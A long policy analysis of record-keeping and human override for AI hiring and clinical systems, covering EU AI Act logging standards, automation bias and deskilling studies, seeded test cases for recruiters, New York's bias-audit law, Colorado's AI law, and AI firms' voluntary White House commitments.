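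A complete list of actions may still not reveal which one caused the result. An analyst could rerun the agent with one step changed and see whether the outcome differs, but agents make partly random choices. Mahale constructed a four-step example in which a step with no influence can appear exactly as influential as the decisive one if the later steps draw fresh random numbers in the rerun. Reusing the original random numbers separates the two steps in most runs, but in about one in ten the decisive step also appears to have no effect. The analyst can reuse the numbers only if the log has preserved them, and Mahale knows of no monitoring tool that records everything the analysis needs. He had no live system to test the method on. For most complaints, a plain list of what the agent read and did would already be a great improvement.

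### The state of the standards

The international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in 2026, and its European companion was still awaiting approval at the end of September, according to Zhao. In Europe, the international standard is due to be published on 14 June 2027 and the companion on 30 May 2027, about half a year before the duties for recruitment systems begin. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the first AI Act standard the European Commission cited in the Official Journal covers quality management. Following that standard therefore creates no presumption that a company's logs are adequate.

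The European and international drafts differ on how long to keep logs. Where harm would be irreversible, the European draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. A lost job opportunity might well qualify, and the period could then run far beyond the AI Act's six months. According to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the international draft limits long-term storage to logs that regulation or other law requires. Fewer logs qualify while the Act's own duty is postponed.

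There is less guidance on what to log for AI agents. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI in an organisation, specifies no log of an agent's session. A separate security standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, calls for a record of who approved an agent's action, along with the time, parameters and outcome. Companies adopt it voluntarily, so it puts little pressure on a vendor that sees no use for such a record.

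### How Swedish telecom operators deleted their records

For a few days in 2014, companies could decide what to do with large stores of customer records after a court struck down the legal basis for keeping them. The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 required telephone and internet companies to store customers' traffic and location data for up to two years, for use against serious crime. On 8 April 2014 the EU's Court of Justice declared the directive invalid because it interfered with fundamental rights, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *EU High Court Overturns Telecom Data Retention Requirements* (2014) reports. The Swedish act implementing it was still law.

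Bahnhof, an internet provider that markets itself on free speech, announced the same day that it had stopped storing the data and erased what it had. Two days later, the Swedish telecom regulator said it would not act against companies that stored nothing (Schlyter, 2014, *Internet- och telekomleverantörers lagring av uppgifter efter domstolens beslut*). *Four of Sweden's telcos stop storing customer data* (Perry, 2014) reproduces a press report in which a spokesperson acknowledged that Swedish legislation hadn't changed but expected difficulties in enforcing it. Tele2, Telenor and Bredbandsbolaget also stopped storing data, and the four companies said they had erased six months of logs, according to OVPN, which sells privacy services. Nobody appears to have checked the deletions independently.

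No police department or doctors' practice dropped a control this quickly, which is what the two-threshold model would predict. The operators had already paid for their storage systems, and their trade association, IT&Telekomföretagen, complained in *IT&Telecom companies comment on the annulment of the Data Retention Directive* (2014) that the investments were now probably wasted. But the retained data was of little use to the operators, who received between 150 and 790 kronor when the authorities asked for information about a customer. Erasing it cost almost nothing.

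The Court had objected to the storage itself, so a company that carried on risked violating its customers' rights, and stopping was not neglect. Schlyter, a member of the European Parliament, argued that it would be more logical to act against companies that kept storing data than against those that had stopped. In the model, the sanction now counted against keeping the control instead of for it. The trade association had also opposed the directive on privacy grounds from the start. The operators would have deleted the data whether they respected the ruling, disliked surveillance or wanted to save money.

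The regulator's announcement probably mattered too. Elsewhere in Europe, many providers waited for their governments to decide, and the Dutch justice minister wanted them to keep storing data, according to TorrentFreak's *European ISPs Can Stop Logging User Data, Court Rules*.

In October 2014 a Stockholm court upheld the Swedish rules, and Tele2 appealed (DFRI, 2023). In December 2016 the Court of Justice ruled against the Swedish and British laws. According to EPIC's *European Court of Justice Holds that Data Retention Laws Violate EU Law* (2016), companies could store such data only as far as billing and payments between networks required, and for a limited time. Restarting storage after the October 2014 ruling could not recover the missing months. Similarly, an AI vendor can rebuild its logging system by December 2027, but no one will be able to reconstruct a rejection from 2026 whose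 record is gone.

Privacy law could push an employer with a CV-screening log in the same direction. Once Articles 19 and 26 apply, the six-month minimum will give the employer a clear reason to keep applicants' data. Until then, it needs another reason, such as a possible discrimination claim, or it may have to delete the records. An empty archive in 2027 will therefore not prove that the employer neglected its log. A written deletion schedule would support the explanation that it deleted the records to comply with privacy law. So would surviving records of model versions, cut-off scores and daily totals, which privacy law gives no reason to delete because they identify no applicant.

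## How an override works and why it fails when unused

An employer with a full log of its CV-screening system can count how often recruiters reversed a score. If they reversed 1% of rejections last year, the system may have made few mistakes, or the recruiters may have missed most of them. The log would look the same in both cases. The employer can distinguish them only by testing the whole override path, including whether recruiters notice mistakes, because pressing the "reverse" button tests only the last step.

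### Four links

Suppose the system misreads a good applicant's CV and gives her a score of 41. She gets an interview only if a recruiter notices that something may be wrong, judges correctly that the score is too low, has the authority and time to act, and presses a button that works. If the chances of these are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.98, the chance that the whole override succeeds is

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 0.49.

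The figures are illustrative. Each is conditional on the earlier links succeeding, so 0.7 is the chance that a recruiter who has noticed a problem judges it correctly. Multiplying them is therefore valid even if the links influence one another.

The button works 98% of the time, but the override succeeds only about 49% of the time. A perfect button would raise that to only 50%, while raising the figure for judgement from 70% to 85% would raise it to 60%. However, it is much easier to show an inspector a working button than good judgement.

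The 0.9 for noticing also assumes that the recruiter opens most of the doubtful files. If the system rejects 120 of the day's 200 applicants and she opens ten of those at random, she has only about an 8% chance of seeing the misread CV, and the override works less than 5% of the time. The figures are also averages, so they will be lower on some days. When she is covering for a colleague, the first three might drop to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, which would give the override a 28% chance of working.

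### Proof tests for the mechanism

An emergency shut-off valve at a chemical plant can stick without anyone knowing, because it normally stays open. Engineers therefore run proof tests, closing the valve on purpose, and the frequency of these tests determines how much they can rely on it.

Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults that nothing reveals, and T the time between tests. If faults occur at random, the chance that the valve has failed by a time t after the last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when that number is small. The chance rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, so on average it is

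λT/2.

Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand. If λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one fault in about 57 years, the average probability is 0.0088 with yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours) and 0.026 with a test every three years. IEC 61508, the international standard for such systems, sorts rarely used safety functions into bands called safety integrity levels. Level 2 covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01, and level 1, which is less reliable, covers 0.01 to 0.1. By this measure, the valve drops from level 2 to level 1 solely because the plant skips two of every three tests.

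The formula applies to a single device with rare, random hardware faults, and it assumes that each test finds every fault and that repairs take almost no time. If the yearly test misses a tenth of the faults and nobody replaces the valve for ten years, the average is about 0.017, which is again in the lower band. A test of the "reverse" button can be incomplete in the same way. An engineer who presses it and sees the score change on the screen hasn't checked whether the rejection email still goes out.

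Software faults usually arrive with a particular release, rather than through random wear as in a valve, and from then on the button fails every time under the same conditions. Suppose the vendor issues 26 releases a year and each has a 1% chance of breaking the override. The chance that at least one breaks it during the year is 23%. With annual testing, a broken override could go unnoticed for most of the year, so the right time to test is after each release. Adding a backup helps less than it would with valves, because a second copy of the software has the same fault.

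The formula fits people even less well. A recruiter gets practice from working through a difficult test case, whereas closing a valve doesn't improve it. She may also take more care if she knows about the test, just as hospital staff in São Paulo washed their hands more often when observed. Her lapses also cluster on busy days or late in the afternoon, so they have no constant rate to use as λ.

### Noticing and judging

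Automation bias makes people worse at the first two links when a machine has already given an answer. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis on screen and once without. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%.

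It also misled them. In 132 of the 8,000 readings with AI, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after the AI did. These cases made up 45.5% of all the mistakes that clinicians made with AI, a figure that sounds worse than it is. There were only 290 such mistakes, compared with about 1,020 without AI. For an override, the more useful comparison is between the scans that the AI read correctly and those it got wrong, which the study's breakdown of outcomes makes possible:

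| | Share of readings | Clinicians right without AI | Clinicians right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90.9% | 88% | 99% |
| AI wrong | 9.1% | 77% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, clinicians still reached the right answer two times out of three, close to the illustrative figure of 63% for noticing and judging together. But they would have done better on those scans without the AI's output. Chance probably explains little of the difference, because when the AI was right, clinicians who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer in only about 0.4% of cases. However, the scans the AI got wrong may also have been harder for people to read consistently.

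Before the test, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of correct and incorrect AI diagnoses and warned them not to rely on the system when its confidence was low. A coloured bar beside each scan showed that confidence. The AI still misled the clinicians most often where its stated confidence was only 25%. The researchers interviewed 20 of them afterwards, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. Recruiters whose employer asks whether the scores influence them are likely to deny it just as confidently.

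Mammogram readers did much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced ones. The review cautions against applying these figures to practice, since the AI was simulated. The readers had also been led to trust the AI, whereas the clinicians in the knee study had received warnings, which may explain some of the difference.

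Similar results come from other tasks. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians in one study accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and some patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians deferred to a large language model even when it was wrong. In two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged answers with help from an AI that was usually but not always right, and it was hard to give them assistance that made a real difference.

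Clinicians became less accurate when they received predictions from a deliberately biased model. Explaining the model's reasoning did not significantly reduce that loss of accuracy, as a physician who was not involved in the study noted in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

Withholding the AI's answer in doubtful cases looks more promising. In the knee study, researchers simulated withholding it on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Misled readings would have dropped from 132 to 77, but the AI would also have no longer corrected the clinician's mistake in 27 of the 833 readings where it had done so. Some of the researchers hold a patent related to the model. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) has since explored the same idea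 as a way to keep clinicians from relying on predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients.

A recruiter works under conditions that make automation bias worse. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine classes a case as normal and needing no action. In CV screening, the equivalent is a low score, because a rejected applicant creates no further work.

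### Losing the skill

A person can override a system well only if they can still do the task themselves. The best evidence on whether that ability fades comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

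The comparison was not randomised, and a heavier workload is another plausible explanation. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noticed that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Doctors with nearly twice the work may have looked less carefully. The number of advanced adenomas per examination also stayed the same, although these are so rare that the study could easily have missed a change.

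A Norwegian trial found no significant lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It counted polyps of at least five millimetres, a rougher measure than counting adenomas. The six experienced doctors found at least one such polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The odds of finding one were 7% lower, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a modest decline is possible but one as steep as the 31% decline in Poland is unlikely. The seven inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but their results afterwards did not differ significantly from their results before it.

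Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling may therefore wear off once people work alone again. Or the experienced Norwegians may have had little to unlearn, because the AI had not improved their results.

A recruiter whose CV-screening system goes down for an afternoon is in the position of the Polish doctors, while one whose employer abandons the system has time to recover, as the Norwegians may have had. But the Polish doctors kept in practice by working unaided on some days. Many recruiters may never rank CVs from scratch again, so their skill could fade further than either study suggests. The knee scans and mammograms are better evidence of what happens when a doctor sees a wrong suggestion and has to reject it, which neither study measured.

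### Authority and time

A recruiter who spots a wrong score may still have good reasons to let it stand. Suppose she has half an hour a day to review ten files. Confirming a rejection takes one click, but reversing it takes five minutes of written justification, which is most of the time she has for two other files. Her manager may also ask why she overruled the system if the candidate turns out badly, whereas nobody will find out if she lets a good candidate go.

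*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a matter of organisational design first and screen design second. The person overseeing the system must know that she may override it, and doing so must not harm her career where managers measure throughput. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues give an example from manufacturing in *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the whole factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Without that protection, the cord would still work, but workers would probably pull it less.

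An override can also fail because it comes too late. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, lists badly placed approval points among the weaknesses of human review, along with automation bias, workload and incomplete information. If rejection emails go out at midnight and the recruiter reviews scores the next morning, she can still override a score, but the applicant already has the email. Once the employer has filled the post, reversing the rejection can no longer get the applicant that job.

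These problems led Green to doubt the whole approach. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies. He found that they rely on people to do oversight they are mostly unable to do, and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms because a human seems to be in charge. He argues that giving staff explanations, training or the power to override does not solve the problem. When something goes wrong, blame also shifts from those who chose or built the system to front-line staff.

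The knee study only partly supports Green's argument. People caught fewer errors when they saw the AI's answer, despite training and a confidence display, but they still caught two-thirds of them. The mammogram study supports his argument better, since most readers missed most of the errors. Human oversight seems to range from fairly useful to nearly useless depending on the task and conditions, and either kind satisfies a mandate that does not require anyone to measure it. Policymakers still rely on it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

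### What staffing and training records leave out

The AI Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system. An inspector can't observe this ability directly, so she relies on a document that names the responsible recruiter and a certificate that the recruiter attended a course. Bauer calls such procedural evidence a poor proxy. He argues that the ability to override leaves no mark on the system's output and decays when the system is good, because people then rarely need to use it.

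Two employers could have identical files, each showing that a recruiter has been named and trained. One recruiter rereads doubtful CVs and argues with the vendor about them, while the other has clicked "confirm" on every score for eight months. The second employer may even have better paperwork, because its recruiter has had more time to complete it.

Bauer makes his claim about decay to support a theoretical model of liability law, and he did not measure decay. He also runs a compliance advisory firm. The colonoscopy studies give the claim only mixed support. His point about proxies has stronger support. All 40 clinicians in the knee study had received training that included examples of the AI's mistakes, but the AI still misled clinicians at every level of expertise. An accurate record of their training would not have shown this.

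The records can expose the worst cases, since an employer that has trained nobody almost certainly has no working override. Confirming that an override works requires direct evaluation, which *VITAL* recommends for human review as for any other control. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who focus mainly on the companies that build the most advanced AI, apply the same standard to the power to stop a system, which they call "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it.

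### What a low override rate means

The override rate looks like direct evidence, and any log that records reversals provides it for free. But it combines two unknown quantities, how often the system is wrong and how often the recruiter catches it. In this example, all the reversals are correct:

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that the recruiter reviews | 1,000 | 1,000 |
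| Rejections that are wrong | 11 | 100 |
| Rejections that she reverses | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong rejections that stand | 1 | 90 |

Override rates alone would not distinguish Employer A from Employer B. Employer A has a good system and an alert recruiter, while Employer B has a poor system and a passive recruiter, who together harm 90 people.

A high override rate is no easier to interpret. It can mean that a careful reviewer is correcting a poor system, or that a reviewer who dislikes a good system is rejecting its advice. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced doctors may have been averse to the polyp software. Similarly, a recruiter who reverses scores out of irritation may reject good advice along with bad. Changes in the rate are also ambiguous. If it falls from 3% to 1% after an update, the model may have improved, as the vendor will say, or the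 recruiter may have grown tired of checking.

Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, since anyone who has to reverse 3% of scores can do so without reading any CVs. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against treating the number of stops as a score, and would rather count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. That measure works better for a board that openly debates its decisions. For a recruiter working alone through a queue, it has much the same ambiguity, because a year without challenges could mean that the decisions were good or that nobody checked them.

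### Seeded test cases

One way to separate the two quantities is to plant known errors. The employer adds invented applications to the recruiter's ordinary queue, each with a CV that deserves an interview and a score that wrongly rejects it. She doesn't know which applications are invented. The share of these rejections she reverses is an estimate of how often she catches real errors. Airport security uses a similar method, projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice.

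The employer can use this estimate to interpret its override rate. Suppose the recruiter reverses ten of 1,000 real rejections. If she catches 90% of the planted errors, the system probably made about 11 mistakes and one got through. If she catches 10%, it probably made about 100 and 90 got through. The calculation works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and her real reversals were correct. The queue therefore also needs some invented applicants whose low scores are right, because otherwise a recruiter who reversed every rejection would get a perfect result.

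A seeded case can test all four links at once if the employer follows it to the end. With the chances from the first example, an interview invitation would reach the invented applicant's email address 49% of the time. The employer can use the log to help locate the failures. If the recruiter never opened the file, she probably had no chance to notice the error. If she reversed the score but the rejection email went out anyway, the mechanism failed. If she opened the file and confirmed the score, the employer would have to ask her why, because she may have misjudged the CV or lacked the time to justify a reversal.

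Estimating the recruiter's catch rate with reasonable precision takes many cases. If she catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the best estimate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. Reviewing 100 cases at three minutes each would take her five hours, and they would make up under 5% of the files she reads in a year. Creating the cases would take longer, because someone has to write a believable CV for each one and experienced colleagues have to agree that the candidate deserves an interview. At an hour per case, that is 100 hours, almost as much as the 110 hours a year she spends on the review. These are guesses, since published figures are hard to find, but a small employer would probably want its vendor to prepare cases for many customers at once.

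The employer must remove invented applicants before they take an interview slot from a real person. It must also mark them in the log, in a field that the recruiter can't see, or an investigator will later count them as real. Using real applicants with falsified scores would take less work, but any mistake in restoring the true score could cost someone a job.

Staff may see the tests as a trap. If managers punish recruiters for missed cases, the recruiters will learn to spot the invented CVs instead of the system's errors, and some may lose the motivation to look carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions known-wrong cases as part of training, which may be the easier way to introduce them. A recruiter who learns the same day that she missed one gets practice she would otherwise rarely get with a reliable system.

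If real errors are rare, planting more also keeps the recruiter alert, so she will probably catch a higher share of errors during testing than she otherwise would. An employer that tests for one month and then stops should expect her catch rate to fall. Single test cases also can't show whether she would notice a pattern, such as the system rejecting women over fifty more often than similar men, because no individual CV contains the evidence.

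The AI Act doesn't require such tests, but some employers will have their own reason to run them. If a recruiter catches one error in ten, her 110 hours of review a year achieve very little, and her employer would presumably want to know that.

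## What AI companies do when rules are weak, postponed or repealed

New York City has regulated software like the CV-screening system since July 2023, but for most of that time hardly anyone has checked whether employers comply. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers tools that score or recommend candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses one must get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool.

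A bias audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If the tool advances 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 21/30 = 0.7. By a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio under 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. A bias audit contains only totals, so it can't replace an audit trail, which shows what happened to a particular applicant. But it is also a control that mainly benefits outsiders, so it's a fair test of what employers do for outsiders when enforcement is weak.

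### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

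The sample came from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. But other counts are similarly low. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months. By September 2024, a public tracker listed 25 companies that had posted audits, including two that had since taken them down, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

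These figures don't establish that 95% of employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people have reached. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how their recruiters use the score. Outsiders can't see how the score is used, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it.

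Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". If the students didn't find an audit on an employer's website, the employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have concluded that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have an audit that it decided not to post or posted where the students didn't look. An outsider can't tell which of these employers are breaking the law.

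Consumer Reports emailed the employers on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. To comply, one employer had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs. The two-threshold model leaves out the option of giving up the system instead of adding the control.

The exemption also gives employers a reason to claim that they have a working override, because an employer that says its recruiter's judgement counts for more than the score can argue that it needs no audit. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who writes about hiring software, described this to Columbia News Service as a loophole. Seeded test cases would be a much better way to find out whether the recruiter actually disagrees with the system than asking the employer.

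### Audits that employers paid for and kept private

Some employers appear to have withheld their audits deliberately. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid them to audit a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the result. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have impact ratios under 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were that low. One employer had removed a report with two low ratios before the students began their search. Selective posting would explain all of this, although errors in the audits could also have contributed.

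Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, but a posted ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant's lawyer or a federal regulator build a discrimination case. The maximum fine for a continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more. As with the Swedish telecom operators, part of the legal risk discourages companies from using the control. Better enforcement of the posting rule would help, but an employer with a bad enough result might still choose to pay the fine.

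### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In September 2024, it told Columbia News Service that it had received none. The absence of complaints is little reassurance, because people had trouble making them. Auditors from the New York State Comptroller's office later called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring software. In 75% of these test calls, the hotline misdirected the caller and the department never learned of the call.

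The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had neither used its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add incomplete documentation to the department's failings, which suggests that the regulator needed a better audit trail of its own. (Their firm sells bias audits, and DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers.)

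Even a careful review of posted audits would miss employers that ignored the law and published nothing, so posting an audit could increase an employer's chance of a fine. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. If it follows through, repeating the student search would help show how enforcement affects compliance, because the law's text would be the same and only the enforcement would have changed.

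New York is weak evidence about whether companies keep established controls, because most of these employers may never have had an audit. It is better evidence about the vendor that had not started its log when the EU moved the deadline. New York's law was in force and set a daily fine, yet very few employers showed any sign of complying.

### European companies after the postponement

No published survey appears to compare the same companies' work on logs and human oversight before and after the EU's postponement. The two available surveys each cover a single point in time, and neither was designed to answer this question.

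Mondaq's *AI Survey 2025* gives some idea of how prepared organisations were before the delay. A quarter of respondents did not know whether the AI Act would treat them as providers or deployers, which determines many of their duties. While 28% were developing AI tools in-house, only 14% expected the Act to affect them greatly. Organisations that didn't know which duties applied to them had probably not gone far in building the controls. After the delay, Ethisphere, a corporate compliance company, published data from 134 organisations. It reported that ethics and compliance teams were adopting AI faster than they could document, monitor or measure it. This is discouraging because these teams are supposed to keep other departments' records in order, but it doesn't show whether their efforts had slowed since the delay.

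Advice to companies is much easier to find than data on what they do, and nearly all of it is to carry on despite the delay. In March 2026, before the amendment had passed, tportal's *Europski parlament odgađa ključne dijelove AI Acta* relayed a CIO article in which analysts and consultants almost unanimously told companies to continue as if the rules already applied. In TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here*, an executive at Optro, which sells governance software, said companies should not treat the delay "as an excuse to wait". An executive at Informatica, a data-management company, made a similar point in ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’*.

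Most of these people work for firms that sell what they recommend, though their advice could still be right. Doug Barbin of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' compliance, warned in March that companies that waited would be badly exposed if negotiations overran the August deadline. Companies that waited avoided that exposure by only six days.

An executive at SambaNova, an AI hardware company, is more optimistic. In TechRadar's *Regulated industries are already ahead of the AI Act*, he argues that banks and other regulated firms are careful with AI even when nobody forces them to be. His main example is that they run models on their own hardware to keep sensitive data in-house. This may be good practice, but SambaNova sells hardware for that purpose. Keeping data in-house also has little to do with whether a bank can reconstruct a credit decision or whether its staff can reverse one.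 Banks also have other regulators, so their behavior is poor evidence of what companies do without regulators.

*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that European banks welcomed the delay. The Week's *Why the EU is rolling back AI restrictions* reports that shortly before legislators agreed on it, the heads of companies including Airbus, SAP and Siemens publicly warned that Europe risked regulating itself out of the AI race. Neither reaction shows that companies stopped working on the controls, since a company can lobby against a deadline and still keep a good log. But the delay would have been worth less to these companies if they had already put most of the required controls in place.

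Customers may put some of the pressure on vendors that the law no longer does. The Optro executive says corporate procurement teams now screen vendors for AI-specific risks, and he advises them to look at test results, certificates and who is liable if something goes wrong. An employer that won't buy a CV-screening system without a usable log gives the vendor a reason to build one now. However, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, co-founder of the governance company Trustible, told TechTarget that companies wrongly assume that general certificates for information security or AI management prove compliance with the Act. If a buyer accepts such a certificate instead of a usable log, the vendor has little reason to build the log.

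The exemption for products already on the market creates the opposite incentive. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, warned that it encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems before the rules start, because those systems carry the most duties. He said this before the amendment passed. Regulators could check whether launches have sped up only if they knew what was on the market.

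### The case for waiting

Some companies that paused their preparations may have had a good reason. Andreas Splittgerber, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, told TechTarget that the Act's text is very broad and defines outcomes, while the standards are meant to give companies a clear list of steps for complying. A vendor that built its log in early 2026 therefore had to guess how long to keep entries, how to protect them and what format an authority would want. If the vendor later has to rebuild a quarter of a €400,000 log, starting early will have cost it an extra €100,000.

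The standards could be late again even under the current timetable. Deloitte points out that nobody knows what would happen then, though the Commission can issue its own technical specifications as a fallback. A cautious vendor might have to work from a draft standard, then the Commission's specifications, then the final standard.

This argument is strong for the parts of a log that exist mainly to prove compliance. It is much weaker for basics such as the model version and the cut-off score, which will probably stay useful under any sensible standard. It hardly applies to some parts of an override, because an employer doesn't need a European standard to give a recruiter enough time to read doubtful CVs, or to promise that she won't get into trouble for reversing a score.

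A company could therefore reasonably start recording now and leave the formal proof until the standards are ready. This approach would be hard to distinguish from neglect in a survey that covered only whether the company was "on track to comply".

### Colorado's law that never took effect

Companies in Colorado have already seen how early compliance work can be wasted. In 2024 the state passed the first comprehensive American state law on high-risk AI. Legislators later postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May, less than seven weeks before the new date, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the original law will never take effect.

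Colorado's replacement AI law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says it replaces a broad governance framework that would have required companies to manage risks with one centred on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

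The rewritten law therefore still requires records and human review, the two controls that matter most here. An employer that prepared for the old law by writing a full risk-management programme did some work the state no longer requires, but one that built a log and gave its recruiters real authority can probably reuse most of that work. Proskauer, another law firm, has told employers to redirect their planning to the new duties and identify which of their tools the law may cover.

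Employers may have room to argue that Colorado's new law doesn't cover their tools. The law applies when a tool "materially influences" an important decision about a person. That test looks broader than New York's, but it also depends partly on how people use the tool. If employers can decide for themselves that a score has no material influence, outsiders may find a missing record in Colorado as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York.

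CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the bill had broad support from both parties, though *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy campaign group EPIC, describes it as a repeal of significant parts of the law combined with a further delay. For a manager deciding whether to trust the December 2027 deadline, the politics matter less than the record of delay, since anyone who expected Colorado to miss its first two dates was right both times.

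### Promises to the White House

The companies that develop the most powerful AI models have faced fewer binding rules than employers have, and until recently the United States relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight such commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, to report what the models can and can't do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it.

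*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies on whether anything they had published by the end of 2024 showed they had met each one. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, had the six highest scores.

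The commitment with the lowest average score was securing model weights, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. This is surprising because companies have a stronger selfish reason to keep this commitment than any other, since it protects expensive models from theft by competitors. But they have little reason to publish how they guard the weights, and Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence. Some signatories also largely don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The low score probably reflects secrecy and badly targeted promises at least as much as poor security.

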